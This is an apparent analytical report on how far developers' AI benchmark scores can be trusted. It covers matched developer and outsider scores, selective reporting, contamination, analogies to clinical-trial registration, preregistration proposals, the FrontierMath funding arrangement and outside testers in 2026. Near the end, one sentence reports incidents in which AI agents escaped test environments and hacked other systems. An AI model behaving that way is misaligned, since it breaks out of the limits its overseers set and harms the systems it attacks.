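Most scores cannot be compared with a score from another party. Reuel and colleagues assembled 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations.

The one party reporting a score is often an outsider, so many of the 98.2% of scores did not come from developers. Only the developer had reported a result for 15.1% of combinations on agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools. The figure was 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. These shares are low partly because the database imports whole leaderboards of tests run by outsiders. We can infer little from them about a launch table, where many scores are new and nobody but the developer has had time to check them.

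Only 180 combinations, about 0.4% of the total, had scores from both the developer and an outsider. In a separate comparison of 181 groups of results, each from more than one organization, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 groups (52%). Disagreement is therefore common, but this doesn't show that developers exaggerate, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance variation or the direction of the difference, and both scores can come from outsiders.

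Lin and Lin assembled more than four times as many pairs as Donahue had. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported on 148 benchmarks, then found 824 scores from Artificial Analysis for the same models on 13 of those benchmarks. But they wanted to know how much weight a ranking should give to repeated measurements, so they did not use the pairs to estimate developers' bias.

Their results do give a rough idea of how much independent scores change an overall ranking. In a version of the analysis with looser matching, they added Artificial Analysis's scores to the developers' scores and weighted every score equally. Models moved an average of 5.6 places in a ranking of 354. Some of that movement came from counting the 13 benchmarks twice, which raised their share of the total weight from 34% to 44%. The ranking stayed largely intact, although a shift of five places would matter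 near the top.

### Bias and honest differences in setup

A gap can arise because the developer's score is too high or because the outsider's is too low. Suppose a model would score T under settings that everyone accepted as fair. The developer's favorable settings or lucky runs add *a* points, and the outsider's setup costs the model *u* points. The gap is then

(T + *a*) − (T − *u*) = *a* + *u*

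A 5-point gap could come entirely from *a*, entirely from *u* or from any mixture of them. Averaging more pairs reduces the effect of chance but does not separate *a* from *u*.

Epoch AI's tests show that *u* can be large. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would score about 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. Both models often failed to put their answers in the required format, and the harness gave no points for those answers. A developer that accepted any clear answer would report a higher score without exaggerating what the model knows.

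It is often impossible to identify afterwards why a developer's score differs from an outsider's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of about 3 points. The gap would have been significant in Epoch AI's later comparison, which left this model out because it included only one per developer. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

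A positive *a* may not be a bias if customers can use the same settings. The score becomes misleading when the developer hides the settings or compares the result with a rival's score from a weaker setup. A matched pair of developer and outsider scores for the same model would not reveal such a comparison. For example, OpenAI's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 agrees with ARC Prize's own result in the same harness, so the gap between the two scores would be zero.

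On tests of dangerous abilities, by contrast, developers have an incentive to report low scores, because a low score makes a model look safer to release. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* discusses a case in which Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The writer assumes that Anthropic's setup brought out less of the model's ability, allows that there may have been a good reason, and argues that the company should have explained the difference. Researchers who pool safety tests with ordinary benchmarks could miss both biases, because understated and overstated scores would cancel out.

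Running the same model in both setups can separate *a* from *u*. If an outsider uses the developer's settings and obtains the developer's score, the settings explain the gap. If the score is still lower, possible explanations include lucky runs, undisclosed settings and a different version of the model. This works only if developers describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which relies entirely on published scores, warns that harnesses can differ even when two developers name the same benchmark.

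### What matched pairs miss

Matched pairs cannot reveal selective publication. If a developer reports only its best results but reports them accurately, the two scores in every pair will be nearly equal. The launch reports that Lin and Lin collected gave scores for only 10.3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the other scores are probably missing because the benchmark was too old, too new or irrelevant for the model, but developers could have withheld some because they were disappointing.

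To test how much selectively missing scores could matter, Lin and Lin used a separate dataset of 30 older models in which nearly every score was known. They ranked the models on about a quarter of the scores and compared the ranking with scores they had held back. The average correlation was 0.17 when they chose the quarter at random and 0.11 when they favored high scores. The correlation was therefore weak even with random selection, and the selection for high scores was strong, since a score one standard deviation above average was about seven times as likely to be kept as an average one. The experiment shows that selective reporting can distort a ranking, but it does not measure how much it distorts real rankings.

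Donahue's comparison also cannot detect contamination, or training on benchmark data, because it raises both the developer's score and the outsider's. He acknowledges this limit. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) found the largest overestimates on public benchmarks among models in the Qwen and Phi families. It suggests that some models' advantages may come from overfitting, which means doing well on familiar tests without a matching improvement on new ones. Qwen 3's gap of 0.4 points in Epoch AI's table is no evidence either way about whether the model had seen the questions.

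The pairs are also not a random sample of developers' claims, because each one exists only if an outsician chose to run the test. Outsiders need access to both the model and the benchmark, so they can't check scores on private benchmarks such as OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE. They also have reason to prefer tests that are popular and cheap to run. Developers can expect others to check those scores, which gives them a reason to be careful. The average gap could therefore be larger among unchecked scores, though it could also be smaller if outsiders tend to check results that look too good. A better study would draw scores at random from launch tables and have an outsider rerun each test with both the developer's settings and settings common to all models.

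## Trial registration and its versions for AI evaluation

Matched scores cannot show which results a developer left out. Medicine addresses missing results mainly through trial registration, in which the sponsor files a public, dated record of the trial's existence and plan before patients enroll. Researchers have proposed similar records for AI evaluations, but so far no rule requires them.

### What a registry entry contains

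An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register, lists the sponsor, the disease, the treatments, which kinds of patients may join and how many the researchers plan to enroll. It also lists the primary and secondary outcomes and when the researchers will measure each one. The register keeps earlier versions of an entry, so anyone can see what a sponsor changed and when.

A vague registry entry offers little protection against selective reporting. If the sponsor of the migraine pill registers "improvement in headaches", it can later choose whether to report the number of headache days, the average pain score or the share of patients whose headaches halved. It has much less choice if it registers "change in monthly headache days between the month before treatment and the third month of treatment".

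The US register opened in 2000 but filled up only under outside pressure. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, accusing it of concealing the results of paroxetine trials in young people. That September a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005 only if researchers had registered them before the first patient joined. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on the register, reported that the number of trials on it rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005.

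In 2007 Congress required registration of most drug and device trials after the earliest phase of human testing. The deadline is 21 days after the first patient enrolls, which is looser than the journals' rule. Sponsors must also post results, including side effects, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Since January 2017 a regulation has also required results for products the FDA has not approved, though sponsors can delay posting them. Sponsors must also upload the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

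The United Kingdom made registration a condition of ethics approval in 2013. Regulations that took effect on April 28, 2026 made it a legal requirement for drug trials. A sponsor must now register before recruiting the first participant, or within 90 days of approval if that comes sooner. It must publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end and offer participants a version they can understand.

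US enforcement has been weak. If a sponsor leaves a violation uncorrected for more than 30 days after a formal notice, the FDA can seek up to $10,000 a day in fines, adjusted for inflation. But the FDA did not send its first notice until 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had announced no fines.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, and Hughes and colleagues found the same for trials in leading journals.

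### Whether registration changed the results

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from government-funded trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

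Only the later trials had registered their primary outcomes, but other things also changed around 2000, so the effect of registration is hard to isolate. Patients in the comparison groups were getting better routine care, including statins, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have already found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin found little evidence that placebo use or industry funding explained the difference, since the use of placebos had not changed much and trials with company co-funding were no more likely to succeed than the rest.

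The later trials' secondary results suggest that registration played a part. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Without a registered outcome, their researchers could have presented that benefit as the main finding. Up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would then have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005 has the same weakness, since it also compares earlier trials with later ones. Together the two studies make it likely that registration reduced bias, but they don't show by how much.

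Registration does little if sponsors file late, write vague entries or face no checks. Of the 323 published trials that Mathieu and colleagues examined, fewer than half had an adequate entry, meaning one filed before the trial ended that clearly stated the primary outcome. A decade after the journals' rule took effect, the COMPare team still found that 58 of the 67 trial reports it checked had dropped planned outcomes or silently added new ones. The philosopher Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that registering a plan makes p-hacking harder and reduces publication bias to some extent, but argues that it leaves researchers' incentives unchanged. A drug company that registers a trial still earns more if the result is positive.

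### What the CONSORT checklist adds

CONSORT is a guideline for the article researchers publish after a trial. The 2025 version has a 30-item checklist and a diagram showing how many patients the researchers assessed, assigned to each group, lost to follow-up and analyzed. The article should say where to find the registry entry, the protocol and the analysis plan, and give a result for every planned outcome.

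The diagram would be easy to adapt for an AI launch. For OpenAI's coding scores, it would start with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, show 23 excluded for technical reasons and end with 477 scored. Readers could then see that a rival's score covered a different number of tasks.

CONSORT is guidance, and it relies on journals to ask authors to follow it. A 2012 Cochrane review found that, on 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. All five journals in the COMPare study had endorsed CONSORT and still published articles that didn't follow it.

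### PREP-Eval: a registered plan for AI tests

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a registration procedure for AI evaluations. They compare AI developers' incentives with those of drug companies, and complain that recent system cards say little about why the developer chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others. Their procedure has six phases, and the evaluator completes the first three before the main test:

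1. **Goals.** The evaluator states the purpose of the test, what would count as success and how much uncertainty is acceptable.
2. **Design.** The evaluator chooses the benchmarks or other methods, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Plan.** The evaluator sets a timetable and budget, then files everything so far in a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** Small pilot runs come first, followed by the full test.
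5. **Analysis.** The evaluator explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust it is.
6. **Conclusions.** The evaluator writes a final report that explains every departure from the plan and files it beside the original.

The developer of a new coding model could use the first three phases to commit to its benchmarks, harness, effort level and number of attempts, and to the settings for rivals' models. If it later dropped a benchmark, the final report would have to explain why. Carro and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which tests will guide development and which the evaluator will save for the finished model. That would make it harder to train a model toward the benchmarks in its launch table.

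The procedure has gaps. The evaluator may change the analysis plan after a first look at the data, as long as it documents this. More importantly, the registration can be private. A private plan may improve a company's own work, and a trusted outsider could check it, but ordinary readers would learn nothing about the scores the company left out.

A company could also run the whole test first and then register it as if it were new. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and the finished results would then not match the revised plan. Registration has this effect only if somebody reviews the plan.

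PREP-Eval is a proposal aimed mainly at small and medium-sized teams without established testing procedures. Of its six examples, five apply it retrospectively to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so they don't show whether a company would keep to a plan when the results were disappointing.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) provides a little evidence that registration helps. It reports interviews with machine learning researchers who used a registration template for a sample prediction exercise. Several might have produced biased estimates of how well their models would do on new data if they had not followed the template.

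### Registering a study for the next model

Registration protects a drug trial partly because the data don't exist when the researchers file their plan. But anyone with access to an AI model can test it, adjust the prompt and test it again before registering anything. To address this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying model to come out.

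The proposal is for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of documents. To test it, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to determine whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

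Thomas and colleagues ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a result as a successful p-hack if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. For each p-hack, they checked whether the same combination also produced one on the next model.

| Task | P-hacks | Failed on next model | Share | 95% interval |
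|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 74% | 54–88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 73% | 58–84% |

They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced p-hacks on the previous model, and six of these failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the share that failed is about 49% to 97%.

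Many of these p-hacks were probably noise. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time. If every diary result were random, 69% of the p-hacks would disappear on any repeat, even with the same model and new diaries, which is close to the 73% that did in the experiment. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold low to detect small shifts, and they note that a standard significance test would require 59%. Only two diary results reached that level, and neither did so again on the next model.

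Blocking chance findings is still useful, because researchers can publish those too. But the experiment provides less evidence about strong distortions that affect all models in the same way. A researcher who registered the combination with the highest rate of false answers, or the one that had misled the most models so far, still failed at least 60% of the time. When only one company's models qualified, the failure rate was at least 50%, though some of those comparisons had few cases.

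The extra protection did not seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often than not. Testing the next model confirmed the effect about as often as retesting the same model did.

The wait for a new model would usually be short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for a release from any of the four companies. If only OpenAI's models had qualified, the average wait would have been about 38 days, based on the release dates in the study.

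### Guidance from governments and a test of model reports

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The draft is for developers, customers and outside testers, and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST took comments until March 31, and government AI institutes in other countries were still citing the draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI improves what people can do, known as uplift.

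Those institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, is guidance for outside testers. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it as approving the experiments and draft reports before preparing the model for testing. But the definition does not require a public or dated record, and the step-by-step instructions do not include registering a plan.

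More concretely, the network recommends dividing a benchmark into separate parts, because a tester who adjusts prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate how well the model does on new ones. The tester looks at a few questions by hand, uses 70 to 80% of the total to adjust the settings and saves the other 20 to 30% for the final score.

Saving only some of a benchmark's tasks for the final score makes that score less precise. If a model solves about 70% of tasks, its score on a 500-task benchmark has a standard error of about 2 points. With only 125 of those tasks, the standard error is about 4 points.

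Testers should also record which settings they tried and which they discarded. These records would show whether the developers in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's study searched for favorable prompts or used the ones from training.

Another recommendation is that testers compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, in order to detect a faulty copy of a model. This could bias independent scores toward the developer's. A tester who looks for mistakes mainly when a score is lower than the developer's will fix the mistakes that lower scores and miss those that raise them. Checking a random sample of results, including those that agree with the developer's, would reduce this risk.

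STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin was also the checklist's lead author. For most tests, two people scored the report independently, and the team then resolved disagreements and invited the companies to object.

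Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. One of the seven unmet criteria requires developers to state what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. STREAM came out after the three reports, so the companies could not have followed it.

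A test of virology knowledge shows how much these details can matter. OpenAI used a version in which models had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's creators later recommended a harder version in which models had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format may have hidden an increase in a dangerous ability.

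STREAM is a proposed standard that developers can ignore, and the documents from NIST and the international network are voluntary guidance. The European Union's code of practice is closer to a rule. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it requires tests for severe risks to be valid and reproducible, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

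No leading developer appears to have publicly preregistered the evaluations for a model launch. Some government testers preregister evaluations internally. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute does so and has found that this speeds up its work.

### When AI is the medical treatment

The rules are stricter when researchers test AI on patients. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to care with or without an AI tool and measures their health, the study is a clinical trial, and the journals' registration rule applies as it would for a drug. *NEJM AI*, a journal about AI in medicine, has also had its own rule since 2025.

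CONSORT also has a version for these trials, CONSORT-AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes its 14 additional items, including the algorithm's version, the origin of its training data and how people worked with it. Under SPIRIT-AI, a companion guide, researchers should specify before the trial begins the tool's intended use and how they will handle updates.

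A hospital that tests an AI model on patients has to register the study if it wants to publish in a leading journal. The model's developer, however, can announce a score on medical exam questions without registering anything, because running a benchmark does not involve assigning patients to treatments.

Studies that randomly give some people access to AI are randomized trials, but the medical rules don't apply when the outcome is unrelated to health, such as how fast programmers work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 guidelines for such studies. One is that new causal claims should have a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual threshold. The guidelines also emphasize keeping the model version fixed, because an update partway through would change the treatment.

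### Cheap tests, frequent releases and aging benchmarks

A drug company would struggle to register a completed trial as a new one, because the doctors, patients and ethics committee would know when it began. An AI developer could run thirty benchmarks and register the best twelve the next day, and only its employees would know. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a registration template, warns that running extra configurations costs so little that searching for a good one can become routine and "largely invisible".

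If outside evaluators registered their tests before a model came out, they could not choose settings to make that model look good or bad. Epoch AI, for example, could publish its prompts, harness and number of runs, then use them on the next model from each developer.

Registration would work less well for AI developers, because they can test a model long before they release it. A developer would have to register its plan before it had a usable version of the model, and outsiders would have to rely on the developer's word for when that was. Even then, later training could favor the registered benchmarks.

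Sealed test sets, whose questions an outside organization keeps secret, would do more to constrain developers, who couldn't try out settings on the questions or train their models on the answers. NIST began a program of this kind in 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program grades models on data exclusive to it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that the first phase accepts only a few outside models. NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results, because the program started with few tasks.

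Sealed questions don't prevent selective publication. A developer that expects a poor score can skip the test, and one that enters several versions of a model can advertise only the best result. The organization running the test would also need to publish a list of every entry. The questions also may not stay secret for long. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the questions pass through them, and the developer could keep a copy.

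The pace of releases is less of a problem. A developer such as Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1, could register one plan for a whole series of models and publish dated changes. Rivals also release models at short notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1, so the plan could include a rule for choosing the comparator, such as the highest-ranked rival on a named leaderboard a week before launch. Thomas and colleagues use a similar rule for choosing future models and advise making it precise enough for an outsider to apply.

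Registering an evaluation plan is harder when benchmarks go out of date. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after five months, so a plan from the spring of 2026 could have committed a developer to a test it no longer trusted. The developer could still replace the benchmark openly, as researchers may do with a trial's outcomes. If it reported results on both benchmarks for one launch, readers could check whether the change helped the new model.

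Registering a test for an unreleased model does nothing to keep a benchmark useful. Keeping the questions private reduces contamination, but models can still become too good for the test. ARC Prize kept its official ARC-AGI-3 games private, yet the best scores rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the medical journals that made registration common by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Developers announce their scores on their own websites, without needing an editor's approval. The organizations that run popular benchmarks have some of the power that journals have, because developers want to appear in their rankings. Arena, for example, could require developers to publish a list of the versions they plan to enter.

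## FrontierMath, drug regulators and testing by outsiders

The organizations that run AI benchmarks could require registration for entry, but some of them take developers' money. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can each take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement.

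### What OpenAI's money bought

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written new, unpublished problems for it, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public the same day.

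The terms became public only in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
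- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

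Epoch AI replied to an online complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* by saying it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI staff said the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development at all.

Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose among model snapshots, training data and harnesses. Its competitors had no access to the problems, so they could not do this. Epoch AI's project lead believed OpenAI's reported score of 25.2% was accurate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-back problems, which were not yet ready.

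### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's test gave it about 10% on FrontierMath, lower than OpenAI had reported. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) treated the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinize AI benchmarks closely. But there are several innocent explanations, most of which Business Ghana reports in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. OpenAI had also used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The difference in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set still included those 180, the December version would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or about 16%, even if it had failed all the others.

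The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, according to ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier one on its own puzzles. ARC Prize said every version on sale used less computing power than the December version. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. The December version's score on an earlier puzzle benchmark rose from 76% with limited computing power to 88% without the limit, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

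OpenAI had said in December that the 25% required a lot of computing power. Its chart also had a darker bar, probably for a single attempt, at about 7%, which is close to Epoch AI's later result. The 25% was therefore probably genuine, but it did not describe the product customers received four months later. A drug company that tested a pill at 80 mg and then sold it at 20 mg would have a similar problem.

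### Testing on problems the sponsor can't see

Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a harder set of problems that OpenAI also funded, and withheld a larger share from OpenAI than it had in the original tiers. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20. In the original tiers, OpenAI had all 290 problems and 237 of the solutions.

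If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better where OpenAI had the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro's results do not show a consistent advantage:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the larger one is in the opposite direction from the one suspected. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on the hidden problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could not see five of the eight Tier 4 problems the model solved in two runs. But the samples are small. In Tiers 1–3, only a gap of about 15 points or more would be significant, so this check could easily miss an advantage of 5 or 10 points.

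OpenAI's access also helped uncover errors in FrontierMath's problems. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the company found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then ran its own audit, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to flag suspicious problems and mathematicians to review them. It released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, and discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the same page.

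Newer models have made o3's disputed 25% out of date. OpenAI reported the top score on Tier 4, 97.6%, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The revised set has 41 private problems, so Astra missed only one. Unless OpenAI has gained access to more problems since the GPT-5.4 test, it had not seen at least 13 of the 41, and Astra solved at least 12 of those. Leaked solutions therefore cannot explain most of Astra's success. By late September, AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once.

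*FrontierMath Erdős*, one of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks, uses problems that nobody has solved, so a sponsor can't see the solutions beforehand. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Every model has a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

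### How medicine handles a paying sponsor

Medical journals ask authors to disclose who funded a trial and which companies have paid them. The FDA requires a company applying to sell a drug to report its researchers' financial interests. Since 2013, US law has required drug and device makers to report their payments to doctors, which the government publishes in the Open Payments database.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Adrian Hernandez, a cardiologist at Duke University, told the National Academies workshop that institutions must also assess researchers' interests, manage them and enforce the management plan. Epoch AI disclosed its conflict by publishing the terms of the contract, and holding back solutions was a way of managing it.

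Many large trials also have a data-monitoring board, made up of doctors and statisticians who can see each treatment group's results while the trial is running. The sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors normally can't. The board can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed or the answer is already clear. It follows strict statistical rules, because repeated looks at the data produce false positives. If a trial of a useless drug could stop at any of five evenly spaced looks with a p-value below 0.05, its chance of appearing successful would be about 14% instead of 5%. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the board's members, so their independence depends on the rules about who sees the data. No similar barrier keeps an AI developer's staff from seeing scores during training.

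The regulator provides the strongest check. The FDA had the protocols and raw data for the antidepressant trials Turner studied. It reruns companies' analyses and can inspect the clinics that took part. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses and did not begin a pilot project on analyzing patient-level data until 2022.

Giving outsiders access to a trial's records can also support the company's results. In 2010 an FDA reviewer questioned how a GSK-funded trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had counted heart attacks and deaths. The agency had GSK arrange for researchers at Duke to reassess the cases. They reached much the same result as the original trial, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

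GSK paid for both the trial and the reassessment. Companies still fund and run most trials of new drugs, and their fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's drug review program. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, and the company owes it whatever the agency decides. Patients are protected because people outside the company can see the data and refuse approval.

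### Who tests AI models in late 2026

Several kinds of outsiders now examine AI models, but few of them check the scores that developers advertise.

| Tester | Access before release | Safety risks | Advertised capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and similar evaluators | by agreement | yes | rarely |
| Epoch AI, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis | sometimes | little | yes, on the benchmarks they run |
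| US government framework | up to 30 days, voluntary | yes, apparently | no sign of it |
| European Commission | can demand access | yes | only indirectly |
| US Federal Trade Commission | no | no | yes, after publication |

The security company Irregular sells its tests to AI companies, while the evaluator METR examined Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. Both mainly test for abilities that could be dangerous, such as hacking or working for long periods without supervision. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for early access, and a developer that dislikes the results can refuse access next time.

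Benchmark organizations come closest to checking capability claims. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 on a combined index. Epoch AI gave both models and four others real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

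An October test of research mathematics used blinding, another safeguard borrowed from drug trials. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems and had 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, answered nine correctly but cost $1,888 instead of $36. The graders also judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, which an ordinary benchmark score would not show. First Proof promised to publish the problems, answers, referee reports and costs.

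Governments have more power than these groups but have used it for other purposes. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The framework seems to be about security, and nothing public suggests that officials check a model against the table of results published at its launch. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

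Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance with the Act or to investigate severe risks. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed safety incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

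The AI Act could also help outsiders check advertised scores. It requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give that record to the Commission's AI Office on request. In principle, officials could compare the record with the launch announcement, as Turner compared the FDA's files with journal articles. But the Act does not require developers to file a testing plan in advance and follow it. The records are also confidential, so independent researchers could not make this comparison.

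Governments do sometimes test ordinary performance. NIST has long run a face recognition test that uses the same secret images for every company's software, and it publishes the results. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, use the NIST test as a model for keeping questions private while publishing what a test measures and how well it measures it. They warn that a private company running a benchmark may shape it to favor paying clients. A government tester can also have interests. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Chinese DeepSeek models with American ones, which meant evaluating foreign competitors of its own country's companies.

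### The Workado order

In the United States, false claims about an AI model's abilities fall mainly under advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. In April 2025 the agency accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of lacking such evidence.

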